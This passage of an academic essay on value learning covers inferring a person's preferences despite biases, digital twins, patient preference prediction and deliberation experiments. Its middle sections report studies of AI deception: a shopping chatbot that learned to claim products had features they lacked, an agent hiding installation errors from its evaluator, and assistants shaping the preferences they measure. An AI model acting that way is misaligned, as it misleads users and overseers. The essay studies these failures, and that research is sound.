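The last pair produces the same policy because the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. A learner that accepted this pair would predict everything Ana does, but it would take her reward to be $-R$ and so try to help her by keeping her awake.

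Scientists usually reject explanations like these because simpler ones are available. To test whether this works here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Someone who has a program for any pair that fits can apply its planner to its reward function to get $\pi$, and a few more lines of code will turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs in the middle of the table. So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

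$$K(\text{middle pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code. The middle pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$. Counting running time as well as length does not rescue the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the middle ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is only a conjecture, but their result about reversed signs is enough to prevent simplicity from singling out the right pair. They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program,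 but doing so would require knowing which pair that was.

To escape the result, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that it cannot get from observing behaviour. People must share some of these, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. For example, almost anyone watching Ana would assume that she doesn't want to lie awake. This weak assumption excludes the most absurd pairs of reward function and planner, such as one in which she wants to lie awake but fails to. But it leaves two sensible explanations, that Ana is misinformed about dependence or that she doesn't mind it. The harder practical problem is that the assumptions everyone accepts may be too weak to settle the cases where people need advice.

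### Learning with the errors modelled

Before Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Evans and colleagues had built a learner that allowed for false beliefs and temptation. They compared its conclusions about people looking for a place to eat with human judges' explanations of the same walks. Of 50 judges who saw the walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the model's probability of 0.59. When others explained single walks in their own words, the most common explanations were false beliefs, preferences and temptation, as the model predicted.

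This is good evidence that the model's inferences about simple cases match people's. It is weaker evidence that the model correctly infers what someone wants, because the walkers were imaginary and could not be asked. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Evans and colleagues gave their model some of the normative assumptions that people share, then confirmed that people share them. They themselves said that researchers needed a standard other than human judgment.

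Their model also allowed for only a few kinds of error, chosen in advance. A learner that assumes the wrong kind can infer the wrong preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that accounted only for impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

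Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That is not enough by itself, because someone who always pursued the opposite of what they wanted would also be consistent. They therefore added one of two further assumptions. One was that the person is close to optimal, so they trained the learner on an optimal planner before letting it adjust to the person. The other was that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn from those tasks how the person goes wrong. Under this second assumption, a learner could watch Ana play games for money, see how she treats small probabilities, and apply the result to the pill. Shah and colleagues concede, however, that people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

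Shah and colleagues tested these methods on simulated people walking around small grids with rewards on some squares. The simulated people were of twelve kinds, some noisy, impatient or overconfident. For each method, they calculated what share of the greatest possible reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the reward function the method had inferred.

| Method | Average share of possible reward |
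|---|---|
| Assume that the walker is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method in the bottom row best predicted the walkers' moves. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, it predicted 72 per cent of the moves of optimal walkers, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. An exact planning program that assumed the walkers were nearly optimal predicted only 26 per cent of those moves, but acting on the rewards it inferred would have earned 98 per cent of the reward possible. (Often several moves were equally good, which makes them hard to predict.) Evans and colleagues had warned that a model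 could predict a regretful smoker well and still fail to identify what he values. The grids show how large the gap between predicting choices and identifying values can be, so engineers cannot choose between value learners by predictive accuracy alone.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed by their method. Learning the bias helped, but it required a neural network that planned only approximately, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this loss may matter less now, but assumptions are still needed. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how an imperfect memory distorts a person's beliefs and choices, but it assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works, and it acknowledges that its model of memory is probably too simple for real people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement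 Learning* (2024) says that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced them.

A person's errors sometimes help a learner infer their preferences, if the learner understands those errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who could go after either of two rewards. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward they preferred, so their behavior wouldn't reveal their preference. An optimist would take the risk and go for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one they value more.

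Inverse reinforcement learning can also work well at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice has advantages that Ana's decision lacks: drivers choose routes often, they soon find out how long the routes take, and a different route rarely changes what they care about.

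### Telling beliefs from wants

A learner that can offer Ana new choices may be able to separate her beliefs from her desires. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves a result of this kind using choices between an uncertain option and a lottery with known chances. Applied to Ana, the method might go like this:

1. Offer her a small prize if another patient like her becomes dependent on the pill, or a ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability $t$.
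2. Vary $t$ until she has no preference. If this happens at 0.05, she believes that the risk is 0.05.
3. Raise the price of the pill until she stops buying it. If she stops at a price worth 8 to her, her expected cost of dependence is 2.
4. Divide 2 by 0.05. Dependence would cost her 40.

If she had no preference at 0.4 and stopped buying at 6, the same steps would give a cost of 10. A few extra choices can therefore distinguish cases that her choice of the pill could not.

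It also helps if the learner already knows what the person wants. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) tries to recover people's beliefs from their choices in experiments with a fixed reward for a correct answer. It finds that this is possible if people sometimes slip, but that if they never do, a range of beliefs would fit their choices. Suppose Ana could win money by saying whether the risk of dependence is above or below one half. If she never slipped, she would answer "below" whether she believed the risk was 0.05 or 0.4. If she slips more often when her belief is closer to one half, how often she answers "above" shows how close it is.

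*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) goes further by recovering beliefs, even incorrect ones, when the researcher does not know the person's utilities in advance. It uses a model in which people decide how much attention to pay to a choice. In the simplest case, the researcher can infer one part of the person's utility from their choices, whatever the person believes. The other part is much harder to recover, and a researcher who knows nothing about the person's beliefs can identify only some of its features. A researcher who identifies all the utilities can then infer the beliefs from them.

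These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because each assumes most of the planner. If Ana follows the assumed model, enough of the right data will reveal the few things left unknown. But people do not follow any such model exactly, and a small departure can matter. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), researchers can recover the distribution of preferences behind people's choices between lotteries if everyone maximizes expected utility. They cannot always do so if people follow certain rules that closely resemble expected utility, though they can for one important class of alternatives to expected utility.

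Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether a learner could even tell that someone is biased. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice turns out well, and updates their beliefs. The learner sees only the choices. Suppose that a pill really works on a proportion $\mu$ of nights, and that Ana remembers a good night as good with probability $u$ and a bad night as good with probability $v$. It will seem to her to work on a proportion

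$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

If the pill works on half of nights, and she remembers every good night correctly but 40 per cent of the bad ones as good, $\nu$ is 0.7. Biechy and colleagues prove that she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose pill works on 70 per cent of nights, so the learner's estimate of whether she is biased will not change, however long it watches her.

This kind of bias may do little harm when Ana compares pills, because it leaves their order unchanged as long as $u$ is greater than $v$. It matters more when she decides whether any of them is worth the risk of dependence. The proof also requires that the learner cannot observe how well she slept, so a device that measured this could expose the bias.

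Confirmation bias can do more damage. If Ana is more likely to reinterpret a bad night the more she trusts the pill, there is some chance that she will keep taking an inferior pill forever. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether a learner could detect this bias by watching her, but they prove that it could do so by intervening if she starts out confident enough in the pill. If the learner makes the pill fail many nights in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, but Ana will keep taking it. The intervention fails for some biases that do not depend on belief, including any where the person always recognizes a bad night as bad. Biechy and colleagues also describe a gentler version that never forces the person to choose an option. But few people would want an assistant to spoil their sleep to find out how they reason, and knowing that Ana is biased would not by itself show how much she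 minds dependence.

### Whether there is a rational agent to find

So far, the methods have assumed that Ana has a definite reward function and that the task is to find it behind her errors. Some economists make a similar assumption when they treat people's departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what they would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, removing the shell will not reveal its preferences. (They acknowledge in a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, *On the Econ within*, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.)

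Suppose Ana takes the pill when the box is on her bedside table but not when it is in the bathroom cabinet. Neither choice involves misinformation about the pill or an error of logic. If we remove the influence of the box's position because we feel it should not matter, there may be no preference left from which to infer whether she wants the pill. A learner with a single reward function would still produce an answer, but that answer might depend mainly on where she usually keeps the box.

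*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a reply to Infante and colleagues, distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether the person's attitudes fit together. It argues that economists can use structural rationality to explain what purified preferences are without assuming an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, since we can ask what would make Ana's preferences consistent without supposing that a consistent Ana already exists inside her. But she could become consistent by always taking the pill or by never taking it, and consistency alone does not favour either.

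Full-information accounts do not need an inner agent either, because there could be a fact about what Ana's idealized self would want even if her present mind does not contain the answer. So *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* is a stronger objection to a method of inference than to these accounts of a person's good. A learner designed to meet the objection would try to predict how Ana would change instead of looking for a hidden reward function. Her past choices would then be only part of the evidence it needed.

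### Evidence besides choices

The simplest addition is to ask Ana why she takes the pill. If she says nobody gets hooked on it, the learner has good evidence of a false belief. If she says she would happily take it for the rest of her life, the learner has some evidence that $d$ is small. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) develops a method for asking about people's beliefs without affecting their decisions, but it assumes that the researcher knows the person's utility function and that the person's action does not affect the event in question. Neither assumption holds here, because the learner is trying to find out how much Ana minds dependence, and taking the pill might cause it.

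People's stated reasons are probably more useful for finding false beliefs than for finding errors of reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a choice between lotteries in which many people depart from expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ana's opinion about whether she discounts the future too much might be just as changeable.

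The learner could find out more about $d$ from Ana's regret. If she becomes dependent and the cost is 40, she ends up with $10 - 40 = -30$ and will probably wish she had never taken the pill. If the cost is 10, she breaks even and has little to regret. But she could regret taking the pill even if it had been a good choice. If the true probability of dependence had been 0.2 and she had known it, taking the pill at a cost of 40 would have had an expected value of $10 - 0.2 \times 40 = 2$. Her regret might also fade as she got used to dependence, and the learner would again have to decide whether to use 40 or 15 as the cost.

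Later choices are especially useful when the person has learned something since the earlier ones. At the true probability of 0.4, the pill is worth taking only if $d$ is below 25. So $d$ is probably above 25 if Ana stops once she learns the risk, and probably below 25 if she carries on. The learner could infer more from this one informed choice than from years of uninformed ones. The choice is much less informative if she is already dependent, because stopping would then be painful whatever she thought of the pill. People may also take a long time to learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives guarantees for inferring what someone wants while they are still learning to get it, but only under certain assumptions about how they improve, and it shows that no such guarantee is possible in some settings.

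An assistant can also influence the later choices it uses as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They point out that a learner that assigns even a small probability to the new preferences being genuine may get the highest expected reward by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that judged the pill by Ana's later attitude to dependence would have a similar incentive to get her used to being dependent.

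Physical measurements could show how well Ana sleeps, whether her body has become dependent, and how severe her withdrawal would be. These facts would improve the estimate of her risk and might correct her memory of how well the pill works. But they would not directly show how much dependence matters to her, so a learner might have to look at how she makes her decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think his confidence shows he has the better cards. Her choice is the same in both cases. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she thinks she will win or when she thinks she will lose, but only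 if we knew what the variables in the code stood for. With Ana, someone would have to work out which brain activity represents the risk of dependence and which represents how much she would mind it.

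## Experiments on predicting and eliciting better-informed judgments

To find out what an informed Ana would choose, researchers could let her learn what the pill does and then ask her again, instead of trying to infer her choice from her brain. Experiments of roughly this kind exist, but each covers only one part of idealization, such as correcting a false belief or giving someone longer to think.

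### Judging advice after its consequences

In ordinary RLHF, people rate an answer before they know how it will turn out for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suspected that this teaches a system to raise people's hopes. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation with a chatbot, which in simplified form are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

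Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $U(s)$ is how well things would go for the user from that state. The user's beliefs after the conversation are $b$, and $P$ is the prediction of a world model, a program that forecasts outcomes. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making $b$ more optimistic. It cannot raise the hindsight value this way if the world model doesn't receive the chatbot's statements as input. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot therefore has no incentive to mislead, even if the world model is inaccurate.

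They trained small language models to advise customers choosing among three products whose features only the advising model could see. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback. In one version it gave feedback straight after the conversation, and in the other it first saw a simulation of what followed the purchase. A customer's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions had the required 8K screen and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one would give a utility of 0.77.

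With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training, but their utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online, each in one shopping scenario.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
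| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so no one could have used them to choose between the chatbots. The ratings differed once people learned a single fact about the product. This is good evidence that correcting a false belief can change what people approve of, and that a learner trained on uncorrected approval can work against its users.

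The experiment tests very little else about idealization. Liang and colleagues told each participant which feature to look for, so the researchers knew in advance what an informed shopper would want. This would be like telling Ana how much to mind dependence. Participants who didn't buy a television also got no new information, so they couldn't find out that they had passed up a good one.

The feedback used in training came from a language model, and Liang and colleagues checked it against the judgments of 30 participants in each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten. This result is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of doing so in all ten scenarios.

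### Judging with some of the facts missing

Often an evaluator never finds out what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically and in small simulations, without human participants. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the evaluator, who sees only a log.

Suppose that a failed installation is worth −3 to the user if the log reports the error and −4 if it doesn't, since a hidden fault is harder to fix. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When the log reports no error, the evaluator believes that the agent hid a failure with probability $h$, and otherwise did not attempt the installation. The evaluator therefore values this outcome at $-4h$. If $h$ is below 0.75, this is better than −3, so training on the evaluator's judgments rewards the agent for hiding its failures.

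An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. Their proof covers cases where what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened. It shows that an agent the evaluator judges best, but that isn't actually optimal, must make the evaluator overestimate its results more than a truly optimal agent would, sacrifice real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating them, or do both.

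Liang and colleagues give the evaluator more information. Lang and colleagues also consider leaving the evaluator uninformed and having the learner take the evaluator's beliefs into account. In three of four simulated cases, this produced the best behaviour when the ordinary method had not. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one reward function. The simulations also gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, and nobody could specify Ana's beliefs that exactly.

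### Predicting what people think after longer thought

A person may also need time to use the facts they have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict slow judgments from quick ones, which are much cheaper to collect. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who worked on two tasks:

- Estimation: participants gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as the weight of a blue whale and 50,000 kilograms. They answered after 15 seconds, could revise their answer over the next minute, and then had three more minutes.
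- Fact-checking: participants gave the probability that a politician's statement was true. They could search the web and had up to eight minutes in all.

Evans and colleagues scored each method by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the probability it predicted and the one the person finally gave, so lower scores are better.

| Prediction of a person's slow judgment | Error, estimation | Error, fact-checking |
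|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The correct answer, with complete confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The average answer people give when the statement is true, or when it is false | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The third row shows that knowing what is true can be a poor way to predict what people would conclude. A program that always predicted full confidence in the correct answer did worse than one that always predicted 50 per cent, because four or eight minutes of thought left many people unsure or wrong. An idealized self would presumably do better, but its conclusions are further from any that researchers can observe people reaching.

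Quick judgments helped predict slow ones. In the hardest test on the estimation task, Evans and colleagues removed the slow answers from about 97 per cent of the training examples, and the regression's error rose only from 0.098 to 0.114. But the regression did not account for who was answering, so it predicted what people in general would think. Methods designed to learn about individuals mostly did worse.

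Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing predictions of slow judgments. The slow judgments differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped, and they could not separate real differences between people from noise. Two of the three tasks were also about facts rather than what a person wants. In the third, researchers rated how useful papers were for their own work, which is closer to a preference, but too few volunteers took part.

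The project's partner, the research organization Ought, saw it as a step towards training fast systems to imitate judgments that people reach with a lot of help. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the app that collected the data as discontinued. Today's language models encode far more knowledge than the programs of 2018 and could probably predict which questions people find hard, but four minutes of thought would still fall short of full reflection.

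### Simulating particular people

Language models have also made it possible to simulate individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 receives what a participant has said about themselves and predicts their answers to other questions. The table gives its accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

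| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Details such as a person's age, sex and politics barely improved predictions over guessing the most common answer, but the person's own account of their life improved them a good deal. Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it reached 75.2 per cent.

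Richer information did not improve predictions in the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices. The simulated players also kept choosing more like someone who wants only to earn as much as possible. Sharing money with a stranger is not an error of reasoning, so a simulation that makes a generous person selfish replaces her values with the self-interest assumed in economics textbooks rather than making her more rational.

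*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person would. The study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Earlier tests on this dataset gave an accuracy of about 0.72, or 88% of the participants' own consistency, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), another study of digital twins. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' answers.

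The accuracy measure gives partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above a language model given only demographic facts (0.746) and one given no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

A twin can score well on this measure without any information about the individual it models. If nearly everyone wants cleaner air, a twin that always gives that answer will usually be right, but it cannot identify the few people who don't care. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each question. It averaged 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Demographic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.145.

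The two studies used different questions and measures, and Park and colleagues now use a much newer language model, so the gap between their results could have several causes. The harder test is more relevant for a value learner, because an assistant has to predict how Miriam would respond to a life she has not tried. That is more like predicting her answer to a new question than to another item from a familiar survey.

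Both studies test predictions of what people say now. Someone could try to idealize a twin by adding facts to its instructions and asking it again, but success in predicting Miriam's present opinions would not show that the twin's opinions would change as hers would. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographic facts exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments, and that interviews and surveys removed only about half of the exaggeration. New information is also a treatment, so it might change a simulated Miriam's opinions too much.

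### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

If a patient, Walter, collapses and cannot speak, his doctors need to know what he would choose if he could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the counterfactual question and separates it from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. The question involves only a very modest idealization, in which Walter regains his ability to decide and learns about his condition but otherwise stays the same.

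A relative usually answers for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found relatives were wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that they do no better than chance. These claims are hard to reconcile if the choice is simply whether to have a treatment, because random guessing would be right half the time. Discussing the matter beforehand may not help much. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier research suggests that such conversations make relatives less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, without clearly making them more accurate.

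Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values and experience, and about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A model could then estimate a patient's preferences from those of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) adapts the proposal to use a language model trained on data about the individual patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to critics, treats this predictor as still to be developed.

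Such a predictor would be difficult to test on the patients who need it, because they cannot say whether it is right. Researchers could test it on healthy people by asking what they would want if they had a stroke, but most of them would not know what life after a stroke is like. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A predictor that perfectly reproduced everyone's earlier answers would then be wrong about what many of them wanted later. Some of those changes may come from learning what an illness is like, and others from fear or exhaustion, so the later answer is not necessarily the better-informed one.

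### Giving people information and letting them talk

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small moderated groups, and questions experts. The participants then answer the questionnaire again, and their average opinions often change. The procedure combines more information with more thought and other people's arguments, so it resembles Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together". But deliberative polls usually concern public policy, so they provide little evidence about what anyone would want for their own life.

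In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human mediator with a language model. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the model drafted a statement that the group might endorse, then revised it after the members criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is evidence that AI can help people find common ground, but not that their opinions became better informed, since people can also agree with a statement because it is well written or vague.

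A change in the average also does not show that information leads different groups to the same conclusion, which is what matters for the indeterminacy objection. Researchers could test this by giving many groups the same briefing, letting each group discuss it, and comparing their average ratings. Suppose participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30, and each group has 12 members. Chance alone would give the group averages a standard deviation of $30/\sqrt{12}$, or about 9 points. If the averages vary by much more than this after the discussion, but did not before it, participants' conclusions depend on who is in their group as well as on the briefing. Experiments collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give reason to expect some effect of this kind. In them, groups of like-minded people became more extreme after talking to one another.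 Balanced briefings and mixed groups may reduce the effect, but someone has to decide what mix of arguments and participants counts as balanced.

It also matters whether the changes last. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who believed a conspiracy theory became about 20 per cent less confident in it, on average, after discussing it with a language model, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. A preference that depended on such a belief might change with it, or might survive because the person has found another reason for it. Measuring the effect on preferences requires a comparison group, because people's answers also change without any intervention. Park and colleagues' participants gave a different answer to about one survey question in five after two weeks.

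### Informing people also shapes them

A system that talks with people and then measures their preferences has helped to produce those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does, so the same event can be good according to one of the person's reward functions and bad according to another.

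Suppose Walter now values an afternoon of patience at 6 and an afternoon of chess at 4. After a winter of lessons, he would value chess at 9 and patience at 2. If the lessons lead him to switch from patience to chess, the value of his afternoons rises from 2 to 9 by his later preferences but falls from 6 to 4 by his present ones. These figures are the same whether the assistant changes his tastes by teaching him the game or by flattering him every time he opens the chessboard.

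An assistant could refuse to cause any change that Walter would reject by either set of preferences. It would then never flatter him into playing chess, but it would never teach him either, and he might have been glad to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural notions of alignment and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. To separate teaching from flattery, the assistant needs information that the two sets of numbers don't contain: how a preference changed and which ways of changing it are legitimate.

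The effect also occurs in practice. Liang and colleagues' chatbot persuaded many people to make purchases they later regretted, though nobody had told it to deceive them. In a 2025 study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. An assistant that prepared someone to give an "informed" opinion could therefore change that opinion substantially while leaving the person less informed.

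Simulated hindsight avoids one form of the problem, because the chatbot does not affect the simulated outcomes. But it protects only the person's beliefs about consequences from the chatbot's influence. If talking to the chatbot had changed what the shoppers wanted from a television, showing them accurate outcomes would have revealed whether the television met their new standard rather than their original one.

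### The missing test

None of these experiments involves predicting what particular people would want if they were better informed, then informing them and checking the prediction. Such a test could use a choice like Miriam's between knee surgery and six months of exercises, so nobody would need to live two lives.

The researchers would first interview many patients who had received only basic advice, and record which treatment each preferred. A value learner would use the interviews to predict which treatment each patient would prefer after a thorough course of information. The researchers would hide these predictions from the patients and the people informing them. They would then randomly choose which patients took the course immediately and which continued with ordinary care for the time being. Without random assignment, they could not separate the effects of information from the effects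 of time, or from differences between people who seek out information and people who avoid it.

People other than the learner's designers should write and teach the course. If the learner also did the informing, it could make its predictions come true by steering patients towards them. For the same reason, the researchers should test what patients have understood as well as ask what they want, since a course that changed many patients' minds without teaching them much would be a form of persuasion.

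Overall accuracy can be misleading here because most patients may not change their minds. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 do. A program that predicted no change for anyone would be right about 800 patients. A learner that correctly predicted 120 of the 200 changes, and wrongly predicted a change for 80 of the other patients, would be right about 840 (120 + 720). This is a small improvement in accuracy, even though the learner found most of the patients whose first answer was a poor guide. The researchers should therefore report results separately for patients who changed their minds. They should also compare the learner with simpler predictions, such as the average preference of informed patients, and with the patients' own guesses about what they would want if they knew more.

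To find out how much patients' choices depend on the procedure, the researchers could prepare several courses that present the same facts in different orders and formats, and assign patients to them at random. If 60 per cent of patients preferred surgery after one course and 40 per cent after another, at least a fifth would have chosen differently after the other course. Even if 60 per cent preferred surgery after both courses, up to 80 per cent might have chosen differently after the other one, with the switches in each direction cancelling out. Nobody can take both courses without remembering the first, so the researchers could not directly observe how many would switch. They could narrow the range by checking whether patients with similar histories made the same choice after different courses.

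The patients should answer again two weeks after the course, to measure how consistent their informed preferences are, and again a year later, when they know how their treatment went. By then each patient will have experienced one treatment and will know the other mostly from what others say. A patient who had surgery may also have come to approve of it because it can't be undone. If the learner predicted the two-week answers well and the one-year answers badly, it would have learned how patients respond to information about a treatment but not to living with the result.
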